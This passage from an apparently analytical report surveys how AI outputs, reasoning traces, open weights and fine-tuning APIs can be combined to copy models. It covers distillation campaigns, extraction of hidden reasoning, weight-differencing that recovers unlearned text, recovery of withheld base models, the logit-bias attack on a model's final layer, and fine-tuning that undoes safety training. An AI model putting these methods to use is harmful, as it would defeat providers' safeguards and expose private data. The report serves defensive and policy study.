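The largest known collectors of outputs are companies that want to build competing models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of gathering over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

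| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

This averages about 670 exchanges per account, and Anthropic acknowledged that the prompts could look harmless individually. It detected the campaigns from repetition across accounts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax's campaign was still running, and within 24 hours MiniMax had switched nearly half its traffic to the new model. This fits the chemistry experiment's finding that a stronger teacher is more useful.

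Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. The companies allegedly used proxy services, which resell access to models through large numbers of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests for training data with unrelated customers' requests. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) noted that OpenAI and Google had also reported distillation by Chinese companies and that all three American developers treated it as a breach of their terms of service.

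OpenAI reported a further campaign in September. It saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and the number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when it stopped the operation. The prompts were attempts to extract the model's reasoning, so the totals don't measure how much the collectors obtained. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence for this. OpenAI said it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

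US authorities have also warned that six Chinese AI companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

These accounts give little evidence of how much the resulting models gained. Anthropic wrote in February that the accused companies' progress depended "in significant part" on American models. In the case most relevant to misuse, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, distilled cyber capabilities from leading American models. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, links the attempt to the development of GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute found this open model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at producing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞. This improvement is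 consistent with successful distillation, but better training or more computing power could also have produced it.

*The distillation panic*, from the newsletter Interconnects, argues that distillation is standard practice and that using closed models for it has always been a grey area. Its author works at the American institute Ai2 on the Olmo models, which learned from both open and closed models. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight ones. This is a fair argument against treating every student model as stolen. The wide use of distillation also means that logs suitable for training are common, and many come from companies with no harmful purpose.

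### Full reasoning traces and summaries

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A student model can learn more from this reasoning trace than from the final answer, because the trace contains the attempts, checks and corrections that led to the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic withhold full traces from users, and OpenAI shows only summaries.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, tested whether this makes a difference. A model of the Astra class did programming and defensive security work. OpenAI then trained two copies of one student, giving the first copy summaries of the teacher's reasoning and the second the full traces. Afterwards both had a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for correct solutions. 日本時事新聞 gives the scores on two security tests, in per cent, when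 the students could use the most computation:

| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6 | 38.4 |

ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as web browsers. The traces came from permitted, defensive work, yet the student model trained on them became better at attacking software. As in the chemistry experiment, the traces did not need to contain harmful material.

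Full traces were not always better than summaries. When the students could write only about 16,000 tokens instead of 520,000, the one trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%. A student that has learned to reason at length may reach the limit before it finishes. The figures also compare the two students only with each other, so they don't show how much a student learned from the summaries alone.

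Further training may reduce the value of hiding traces. On SEC-bench Pro, the student with full traces scored almost nine times as high as the other student at the start, but only about 1.25 times as high at the end. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers usually test a defence straight after distillation, which is too early because a real attacker would keep training the student. They found that, after reinforcement learning, information easily available from commercial APIs could improve reasoning as much as full hidden traces did.

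OpenAI's results don't fully support that conclusion, because a gap of 7.8 to 9.8 points remained on its two tests. But OpenAI trained only one student, with light reinforcement learning. An attacker who can pay for much more reinforcement learning may be able to close the gap. Hiding traces would then make copying more expensive without preventing it.

### The defences of October and November 2026

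Both companies have nevertheless made traces much harder to obtain. A customer's software often stores an encrypted trace and sends it back with the next request so the model can continue its earlier reasoning. The new rules restrict this reuse.

Anthropic's API now checks that customers return a trace with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they don't match, the customer gets an error or can choose to have the trace removed. OpenAI ties each trace to its conversation and discards it if anyone changes an earlier message. OpenAI also stops older, less protected models from reading the traces of newer ones. The last restriction responds directly to a combination problem, because a well-protected model's trace may be safe until a weaker model in the same product range can reveal it.

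OpenAI also requires businesses to pass a review before they can resell direct access to its models, but not if they only build a model into their own product. Both companies use classifiers to look for attempts to extract reasoning, and OpenAI's also check whether reasoning has leaked into the answer or into the instructions the model sends to other software. OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands of linked accounts a week.

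OpenAI measured the effect with six attacking models, which could change tactics as they went but saw only what an outside user would see. The figures are average success rates in extracting a trace:

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original defences (%) | GPT-6.2 Astra, new defences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about an earlier question | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9 | 0.9 |

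If those rates held for a campaign of 16,000 separate attempts on earlier questions, successes would fall from 8,640 to 32. A real campaign would differ. Both the model and the defences changed between the two cases, so the defences may not account for the whole drop. OpenAI has begun adding some of the new defences to the older model.

Based on actual traffic, Anthropic's early estimate is that collectors now obtain 90% to 99% less data. At that rate, a campaign the size of the one reported in February would still collect between 160,000 and 1.6 million exchanges. The reduction could be a serious loss for a company training a general-purpose model, but the remaining data might still be far more than enough for someone who wants one narrow skill, since some of the chemistry tasks needed only about 500 answers.

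Those 500 were also ordinary answers. The October and November measures mainly protect hidden reasoning, so a student model can still learn from the answers customers see. The bans on groups of accounts are more relevant to collecting those answers, but only if the collector needs enough accounts to be noticed.

Some of the burden falls on honest customers. Developers often shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary or trimming tool results. With OpenAI's new models, this discards the later reasoning. The model then has to think again, which takes more time and money and can make the answer worse. OpenAI recommends adding to a conversation without rewriting it, and offers a compression feature that keeps the reasoning traces.

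Anthropic says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, and it charges for requests it blocks. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI has not given an equivalent figure.

Hidden traces also make models harder to supervise. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong. A summary may omit the first sign of trouble. The objection is strongest for companies that let a model act with little human involvement, which also have the most to lose if it goes wrong. A provider could inspect the full traces on their behalf, but customers would then depend on the provider to spot problems in work that only the customers fully understand.

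### Logs that are already in circulation

None of these controls can affect copies that someone has already made. A trace extracted in July 2026 is as useful for training a student model after the November update as before it. A proxy service could store every prompt and answer it relays and sell the collection after the provider closes its accounts. The buyer would never appear in the provider's records. Some companies, such as Nvidia with Nemotron, also publish their training data, including answers from other models.

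One type of defence remains in the log after release because it changes the text before anyone receives it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a method that selects a teacher model's words partly to make its reasoning less useful for training. In a mathematics test described in a talk on the method, the altered traces lowered a student model's accuracy from 62% to about 45%, while the teacher still answered about 80% of the problems correctly. Most of the text looked reasonable, but it occasionally included an irrelevant fragment, such as computer code in a problem about pocket money.

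The speaker expected that an attacker could get around this by filtering, and reinforcement learning might repair some of the remaining damage. Javaheri and colleagues think defences designed for whole batches of outputs could be more effective. A provider has to apply any such method before it releases the text, because it can't alter a log already on someone else's computer. Customers who need a trace they can check would also have good reason to object to irrelevant material in it.

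The value of an old log depends on which models can be trained on it. In the chemistry experiment, the larger student recovered more from the same teacher than the smallest one did, so a collector might benefit from waiting for a better open model. But if that model already matches the teacher, training it on the log would add little. The best open models have recently been only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, which suggests that general answers lose much of their value fairly quickly. A log on a specialised subject could stay useful longer if open models remain weak there.

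This leaves part of the work to developers of open models, who had no say in what the logs contain. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that before publishing weights, these developers test how much a model improves when trained on a frontier model's outputs, and allow for stronger teacher models in future. A developer that tests only with today's logs could approve weights that become dangerous when someone trains them on next year's logs.

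## Combining several released sets of weights

Anyone who downloads two sets of open weights can subtract one from the other, average them or run both models side by side, and no provider can see it happen. Suitable weights are common because developers often publish a base model (one that has had only its general training) along with versions tuned for conversation or coding, models of different sizes and later updates.

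### Comparing two versions of a model

Training a language model on a sentence usually raises the probability it assigns to that sentence slightly. This increase is hard to detect with only one model, because ordinary sentences are probable anyway. Someone who has the versions from before and after an update can subtract one probability from the other. The part that comes from the sentence being ordinary mostly cancels out, as in a differencing attack on a database, and the effect of the new data remains.

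Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, tested this on small models, including some of the kind that suggest words on a phone keyboard. They scored a phrase by adding up how much more probable the update made each word:

score = sum of [p(word, after the update) − p(word, before the update)]

In one test, the researchers trained one model on Reddit comments and a second on the same comments plus messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. They then compared the models to find the phrases beginning with "Turkey" whose probability had risen most, in relative terms, from the first model to the second. "Turkey searched an American plane" ranked second, although it appeared only six times in the messages and never in the comments. When they ran the same search on the second model alone, the phrase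 was not among the top 10,000 results.

To test what would hide new data, the researchers planted the phrase "NASA used deadly carbon devices" in an update, where it made up roughly one word in 100,000. A five-word phrase can score at most 5.

| How they made the updated model | Score of the planted phrase |
|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch on the old data and the phrase | 3.04 |
| Retrained from scratch, also adding as much ordinary text as the old data contained | 3.04 |
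| Trained the old model further on the phrase and the ordinary text | 3.27 |
| Did the same, then trained it again on other ordinary text | 0.26 |

Burying the phrase in ordinary text made no difference when the model was retrained from scratch. A second round of training hid the phrase well, as long as the intermediate checkpoint stayed private. Checkpoints from just before and after a single training stage can therefore reveal much more than two checkpoints with another stage between them.

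Differential privacy also hid planted phrases, but the model's next-word accuracy fell from about 23% to 12–13%. Showing users only the few most likely words reduced the leak too, but this is possible only for hosted models.

### Versions from before and after unlearning

Comparing versions causes a particular problem when the developer made the later version to remove something. Unlearning is training meant to remove certain data or knowledge from a model, for instance after a person asks a company to delete their records. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the data. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights, which takes much less computation.

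*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) was the first study of this risk. It found that an attacker with versions of a model from before and after unlearning could often tell whether a particular record had been in the training data more reliably than with a standard attack on one model.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, recovered removed text from language models after exact unlearning. Their attacker knew the start of each removed passage, usually the first half, and tried to complete it word for word. The table shows the attacker's success rates in per cent.

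| Removed text | Model | Later version alone | Earlier version alone | Both | Composition gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.3 |
| News articles | Llama 2 7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 | 5.4 |
| Invented biographies | Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| Invented biographies | Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 | 4.0 |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 | 12.3 |
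| Biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The later version leaked almost nothing by itself, so a developer who tested only that version would conclude that the unlearning had worked. But once it was released, anyone with a copy of the earlier version could extract more by using the two together. With Phi-1.5, the attacker recovered more than twice as many news passages from both versions as from the earlier one alone. Adding ten times as much unrelated data as the developer had removed reduced the leak only slightly, and random noise stopped it only at levels that badly damaged the model.

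Approximate unlearning may leak even more to someone with the full weights. The attack in *TRACE* (2026) needs no part of the removed text, because the changed weights reveal which words it contained. Across six unlearning methods, it recovered word for word 90% to 96% of the removed biography entries from Llama 2 7B and 65% to 71% from Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers had fine-tuned both models on the biographies just before removing them, which probably made the text easier to recover than text that appeared once in a model's general training. People whose data stays in the model are also at risk. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that access to the versions from before and after unlearning helps an attacker identify training records that nobody asked to remove.

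The developer can't easily avoid this by unlearning more thoroughly. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that a difference large enough to prove the developer deleted something is also large enough to leak it.

*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) objects that operators normally take the old model offline as soon as they have the new one, so an attacker never has both. This assumption is reasonable for many hosted models but fails for open weights. Wu and colleagues note that users of open models often keep old versions, and that an attacker could have saved a hosted model's word probabilities before the change.

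Comparing the versions from before and after unlearning adds much less for dangerous skills than for private text. Anyone who kept the earlier open weights can use them directly, because those weights still have the skill, so the composition gain is zero. Unlearning offers some protection if the earlier version never left the developer, though a little further training can often restore knowledge that was only suppressed.

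### What a comparison reveals about fine-tuning

Comparing two sets of weights can also show what a developer fine-tuned a model to do. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that an earlier method used the difference between two sets of weights to identify both unlearned topics and the focus of commercial fine-tunes.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested a related method on 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, such as ones trained on false facts about baking cakes. The researchers compared each model's activations on random web text with those of its base model, then gave the differences to an AI agent. The agent was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The trace left by fine-tuning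 mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) later recovered some of what dilution had hidden, by comparing only the scores that the two models gave to possible next words. It still found relevant words when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as specialised text. In a model with 52 planted biases, it found words related to about a third of them without any hint of what to look for.

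These researchers wanted to help auditors find hidden behaviour, and auditors need the base model to do that. A developer that withholds a base model to prevent leaks also makes outside audits harder.

### Recovering an unreleased base model

Withholding the base may not be enough if the developer publishes several models made from it. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves money by allowing only a simple kind of change to each matrix of weights. If W is a matrix in the base model and Mᵢ is the change made for variant i, then:

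variant i = W + Mᵢ

W is the same in every variant, and relatively few numbers determine each Mᵢ. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix contains a million numbers, but about 16,000 are enough to specify a LoRA change of rank 8, a common setting. Someone with one variant knows a million numbers and wants to find 1,016,000 (the base and the change), so many different bases would fit. Someone with five variants knows five million numbers and wants to find only 1,080,000 (the base and five changes). Having more known numbers than unknown ones doesn't guarantee a single answer, but it shows why a few variants can be enough to determine the base when one isn't.

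Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that this works on real models. From five variants of the image generator Stable Diffusion that users had posted online, they recovered the original weights almost exactly. Averaging the five instead gave weights far from the originals. With the language model Mistral-7B, eight variants were enough to undo a round of training on human preferences, and twelve were enough to undo an earlier round of training on sample conversations. The recovery took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

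Both base models were already public, so the researchers could check their results. They knew of no developer that had published several LoRA variants of a secret base. They left open the harder case of models whose developers had adjusted all the weights freely. They knew of no defence at the time.

This is a form of cardinal aggregation, like the troop list that became secret at more than five records. But here the developer can roughly measure the limit by trying the recovery on its own models before it publishes another variant. The developer also controls the whole set, because outsiders can't fine-tune a base they don't have. If they fine-tune a published variant, their models can be used to recover only that variant.

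The harm a recovered base model could do depends on what the later training changed. Anyone can already train an open model to stop refusing requests, so the base adds little if refusals are the only difference. It adds more if the developer used the later training to remove knowledge. It also lets people compare the model before and after that training.

### Adding a small model's training to a large one

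The difference between two versions can also improve a third model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a small model, and someone wants a large model to change in the same way without training it. They can run all three models on the same text and combine the probabilities that the models give to each possible next word:

log p = log p(large) + log p(small, tuned) − log p(small, base)

The result then needs normalising, which means scaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

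For example, suppose there are only two possible next words. The large model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the tuned small model 0.8 and 0.2, and the small base model 0.5 and 0.5. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, and subtracting is the same as dividing:

0.6 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.96

0.4 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.16

These add up to 1.12, and dividing each by 1.12 gives about 0.86 and 0.14. Fine-tuning raised the small model's odds in favour of the first word from even to 4 to 1. The formula multiplies the large model's odds by the same factor of four, from 1.5 to 1 up to 6 to 1.

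Researchers have used this idea, under the names emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning, for benign purposes such as making a large base model follow instructions the way a small tuned model does. The same arithmetic can also weaken a model's safety training.

In its simplest form, the method needs three models with the same vocabulary, and the user has to run all of them for every word. It can also magnify noise. Suppose the small base model gives an odd word a probability of 0.1% and the tuned one gives it 1%. The word is very unlikely under both, but its odds have risen about tenfold. If the large model gave the word 5%, the formula would raise that to about 35%. Wu and colleagues used similar arithmetic to recover removed text and had to rule out words with a low probability under the earlier model, because the raw differences could produce incoherent sentences.

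A newer method avoids running several models by training the combined change into a single model. In *Lightning Weave*, Wu, Han and Cai (2026) started with two specialist models, one trained to reason more accurately and the other more briefly. They compared each specialist with its earlier checkpoint to isolate what it had learned, averaged the two changes and trained a student model to match the result. The table shows average results over five mathematics and programming tests for one student, Qwen3-4B.

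| Changes added to the student | Accuracy (%) | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.90 | 15,723 |
| From the accurate specialist | 59.94 | 15,607 |
| From the brief specialist | 52.62 | 12,235 |
| From both | 59.92 | 12,628 |

The student gained the accuracy of one specialist and most of the brevity of the other. But adding both specialists' changes made it no more accurate than adding only the better one's. For two other students, adding both raised accuracy by 0.1 and 0.8 points more than adding the better one alone. A method that combines different strengths well may therefore do little to raise a single measure, such as the success rate at a harmful task.

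### Merging weights

It is also possible to combine models by adding their weights together. For two models fine-tuned from the same base:

merged = base + a × (model 1 − base) + b × (model 2 − base)

If a and b are both one half, this is a plain average. Merging takes little computing power and produces one model of the usual size. The models normally have to share a base model, because otherwise weights in the same position may serve different functions.

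If fine-tuning gains added up, someone could merge several specialist models into one that was better than any of them. Dang and Ngo (2026) tested this in *One Offset, Many Models*, as part of an audit of 31 releases from 26 groups. All were "decision models", small models that read a record and choose one of a few labels, for instance to send a customer's message to the right department. The table shows the difference in average accuracy over 36 tests between a plain average of the weights in each mixture and the best single model in it.

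| Models averaged | Based on Qwen3.5-4B (points) | Based on Qwen3.5-2B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.9 | +1.8 |
| 3 | −3.1 | +1.5 |
| 5 | −4.7 | −1.8 |

Averaging three or five Qwen3.5-2B models gave results within the margin of error of the best single model. The most successful merge combined two models that were 24.9 and 21.5 points better than their base. The merged model was 26.8 points better than the base, far short of the 46.4 points the two gains add up to.

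This seems to be partly because the groups had taught their models much the same thing. Dang and Ngo found that fine-tuning had given most of the releases a similar constant push, which didn't depend on what the model was reading. Adding the average of this push over several releases to untouched base models improved them by 8.8 to 10.5 points without any training. Averaging two models that both have this push doesn't double it. The other improvements differed between releases, and averaging weakens each of them.

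The merging method also matters. Adding half of one model's change to the early layers of another raised accuracy by 4.2 points, while adding it to the later layers made no measurable difference. The audit is therefore good evidence that simple merging often gives poor results, but it doesn't show that a more careful merge would fail. It also covers only small, narrow-purpose models, and none of its tests measured dangerous skills.

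### Which pairs of checkpoints matter most

If a model may have learned private text, the most sensitive pair of versions is the ones immediately before and after the training stage that added or removed that text. A developer can lower the risk by withholding one of them or by training further before the next release.

For dangerous skills, the combination that deserves most attention is a small specialist model, its base model, and a much stronger model with the same vocabulary. The specialist may be too weak to be dangerous, and the stronger model may lack the specialist's training. Publishing a model family in several sizes makes this situation more likely, since anyone can fine-tune the smallest model and try to carry the change over to the largest. If the largest model's weights are open, a well-funded group could fine-tune it directly, so combining models this way mainly helps people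 who can afford to run a large model but not to train it.

Two specialist models from the same base are a lower priority on present evidence, because merging them often produces a model no better than the stronger of the two. A developer can still test a few merges with little effort. LoRA variants of a secret base need a limit on their total number, because checking them in pairs could miss a method that recovers the base weights from five or more variants.

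All of these checks depend on knowing which models share a base. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, explain that a model can have several parents from different organisations and that current software records this history only partly. Dang and Ngo ran into this problem when they audited 31 releases. One had started as an average of two others, and the published descriptions of eleven contained no information about their training.

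## Fine-tuning APIs and other interface features that combine

Keeping weights private prevents the comparisons and merges described in the previous section only if customers can't work out the weights or change them through the interface. A single interface often has several features, such as returning text, reporting how likely each word was, letting customers favour certain words and offering further training. Each feature is a separate artifact, and a customer can combine them.

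### Two useful features that exposed a hidden layer

Until March 2024, OpenAI's API let customers use two features in the same request. One returned log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave its five most likely next tokens. These help customers judge how confident the model is. The other, logit bias, let customers raise or lower the model's scores for up to 300 tokens before the model turned them into probabilities. Customers could use it to ban a word or limit replies to "yes" and "no".

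*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) combined log probabilities and logit bias to extract the final layer of commercial models. Log probabilities for the top five tokens normally reveal almost nothing about the other 100,000 or so in the vocabulary, but a large bias can push any token into the top five and reveal its log probability.

Suppose a customer adds 20 to the score of a rare word, and the API then reports a log probability for it that is 12 higher than that of a common word with no bias. The customer subtracts the bias to find the real difference:

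12 − 20 = −8

The rare word's true score is therefore 8 below the common word's. One request can compare four words with the common one, so about 25,000 requests give the relative scores of a 100,000-token vocabulary for one prompt.

### How points on a plane reveal a model's width

Before a language model scores its vocabulary, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers. The length of this list is the model's width, or hidden dimension. The final layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, W, to get one score for each token:

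scores = W × internal numbers

Take an invented model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four words, A, B, C and D. Call its two internal numbers u and v. The customer measures the scores of B, C and D relative to A, and the final layer happens to make these u, v and u + v. Three prompts might give:

| Prompt | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Third | 3 | −1 | 2 |

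If the customer plots each row as a point in three-dimensional space, every point lies on the plane D = B + C, whatever the prompt. The customer never sees u or v but can tell that there are two of them. With a width of one, the points would all lie on a line, and with a width of three they could be anywhere. The arithmetic shows the same thing, because the third row is 1.5 times the first minus 0.625 times the second.

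The same principle applies to real models, whose widths are in the thousands. Carlini and colleagues sent random prompts until each new set of scores was a combination of earlier ones. Rounding errors make the match inexact, so the researchers used singular value decomposition, which measures how much the scores vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sharp drop in that variation. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a known width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047.

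The scores also reveal the final layer itself, though not its exact weights. Doubling u and v in the invented model and halving all the weights in W would leave every score the same, so no customer could tell the two versions apart. The researchers therefore recovered W multiplied by an unknown square matrix. The table shows what the attack cost on five OpenAI models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the layer |
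|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the experiment and confirmed that all five widths were correct, but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and estimated the width of a version of gpt-3.5-turbo at 4,096. Their measurement came out between 4,600 and 4,650, but they chose 4,096 because widths are usually powers of two and faulty replies could only have raised the result.

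The final layer is a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it. They also saw no obvious way to extract a second layer, because the rest of the model isn't linear. The attack didn't make anyone more dangerous, but it used two features that each had an ordinary purpose to reveal something the companies had kept secret.

### Separating the features

Google and OpenAI responded by limiting the use of both features in one request. A developer reported in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that after 3 March 2024 a bias still affected which words the model wrote but no longer changed the reported log probabilities. The researchers note in their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), that Anthropic was never vulnerable because its API didn't offer logit bias.

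Separating the two features did not prevent the attack, but it increased the number of requests needed. With logit bias alone, a customer can adjust the bias on a word until the model just begins to choose it, which reveals the word's relative score. The best version of this method took 3.7 requests per score, compared with 0.25 when both features were available. Log probabilities alone can also leak other details. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified the number format a model used for its calculations from only 20 log probabilities, obtained in a single request.

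The higher price also protects less than it seems to, because only one person has to pay it. Finlayson and colleagues showed that someone who has mapped the space in which a model's outputs lie can work out all 100,000 probabilities for a new prompt with about 800 requests instead of 25,000. Publishing the map adds it to everyone else's release set, and it stays useful until the developer changes the final layer.

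Carlini and colleagues considered several other defences. A provider could replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would stop the attack and preserve some of the feature's uses. It could add noise to the scores, with some loss of quality. It could also limit how many requests for each prompt can use logit bias, but attackers could get around the limit by opening more accounts. Pooling every customer's requests to enforce the limit would prevent this but create a privacy risk.

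Both companies have since restricted log probabilities further in their newest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they turn reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow. A reply to J_Kvt in the Google forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* confirmed that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return log probabilities. Neither source gives a reason. The companies may have made these changes more to protect reasoning traces, or for convenience, than because of the 2024 attack.

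### What a fine-tuning API adds

With ordinary access, a customer can influence a hosted model only through the text of each request. A fine-tuning API lets the customer change the model's weights by training it on their own data, so the effect carries over to every later request. The provider supplies a strong base model and the computing power to train it. The resulting private model may do things that neither the base model nor the data would make possible alone.

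Fine-tuning access matters most when a hosted model can already do a harmful task and only its refusals prevent users from getting that help. The Frontier Model Forum notes that current safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capabilities in place, and that fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo that training.

A single fine-tuning service can also produce several versions of a model. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* explains that the service saves a checkpoint after each pass through the data and keeps the last three ready to use. A customer can copy checkpoints between accounts and can train an already fine-tuned OpenAI model again on new data. After one job, a customer may have the base model and three variants, and each further job can add more.

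### Checks on examples, datasets and finished models

A provider can look for problems at three points, the earliest being the individual training example. A classifier can reject examples that are plainly harmful, but researchers have shown that checking them one at a time is not enough, because harm can depend on what a model learns from many examples together.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the examples contain even less of what the model will learn. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service in which the customer supplies questions and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores the answers. The model writes its own answers and learns to produce ones that score well. A provider that read only the questions would not see what the grader rewards.

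Checking a whole dataset can reveal patterns spread over many examples, but not what the model will infer from them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that dangerous capabilities can emerge from combinations of harmless training data, such as general chemistry and unrelated optimisation methods. It was discussing the data developers use to build models, but the same difficulty applies to customers' data. In the subliminal learning experiments, models picked up malicious behaviour by training on lists of numbers from a malicious model with the same starting weights. Customers' variants of one hosted model also share starting weights, although somebody would first need a malicious variant to produce the lists. If a customer trains the same model several times, checking only the latest dataset misses the data from earlier jobs.

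The provider can instead test the finished model. This can catch a problem regardless of its cause, but only if the test triggers it. Suppose a fine-tuned model answers one harmful request in 1,000. If the provider tries 200 such requests, there is about an 82% chance (0.999^200) that the model will refuse them all. A longer test would be more likely to catch rare failures, but it would still miss failures on subjects it doesn't cover.

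After approving the model, the provider can still use stateful monitoring and external filters, which work however the customer has changed the weights.

### When harmless data weakens safety training

Customers can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data could make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. One plausible reason is that ordinary training data consists of helpful answers with few or no refusals, so fine-tuning on it mostly trains the model to comply.

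Checks on the data are unlikely to catch this, because the data contains nothing harmful. A provider has to compare the model's behaviour before and after training. It could also mix refusal examples into the customer's data, but the model might then refuse more of the customer's legitimate requests.

Casper and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that extended this result, using fine-tuning and other changes to bring out harmful behaviour and capabilities in models that had seemed relatively safe. Several of these studies used fine-tuning APIs, so the problem isn't limited to models with open weights. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's built-in safeguards, and that training methods designed to resist this can only make it more laborious.

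### Which hosted models customers can still fine-tune

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform in stages. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. Since 2 July, it has also refused jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start a new job on the platform.

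Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will happen on 14 January 2027. A customer who trained one of them just before the training deadline would have little more than a week to use it. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer wrote that only GPT-4.1 models were available for training on example answers and only o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. If so, customers already could not fine-tune OpenAI's newest models on its own platform.

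Microsoft also fine-tunes OpenAI models for its cloud customers. In mid-2026 its list included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, as well as four open-weight models in preview, one of them Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5 was the most capable OpenAI model on the list, but customers could train it only by invitation and only through reinforcement fine-tuning.

Google's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes how customers can train some Gemini models on example answers. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer who had fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro complained in spring 2026 that no Gemini 3 model could be fine-tuned this way yet, though that may have changed. Google's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers the open-weight Gemma 4 family and describes a service that trains a smaller model on a larger one's reasoning.

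The companies' customer guides give few details about safety checks. According to Microsoft's guide, safety evaluations must finish before a customer can use a checkpoint from a paused job. Google offers an automatic evaluation after training, but it is optional and the customer sets it up, so it can't stop a customer who wants to cause harm. These descriptions don't show how much harmful data the checks would catch. Providers may have good reason to keep the details from attackers, but without them customers and outside researchers have little basis for judging the checks.

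### Legitimate uses that customers lose

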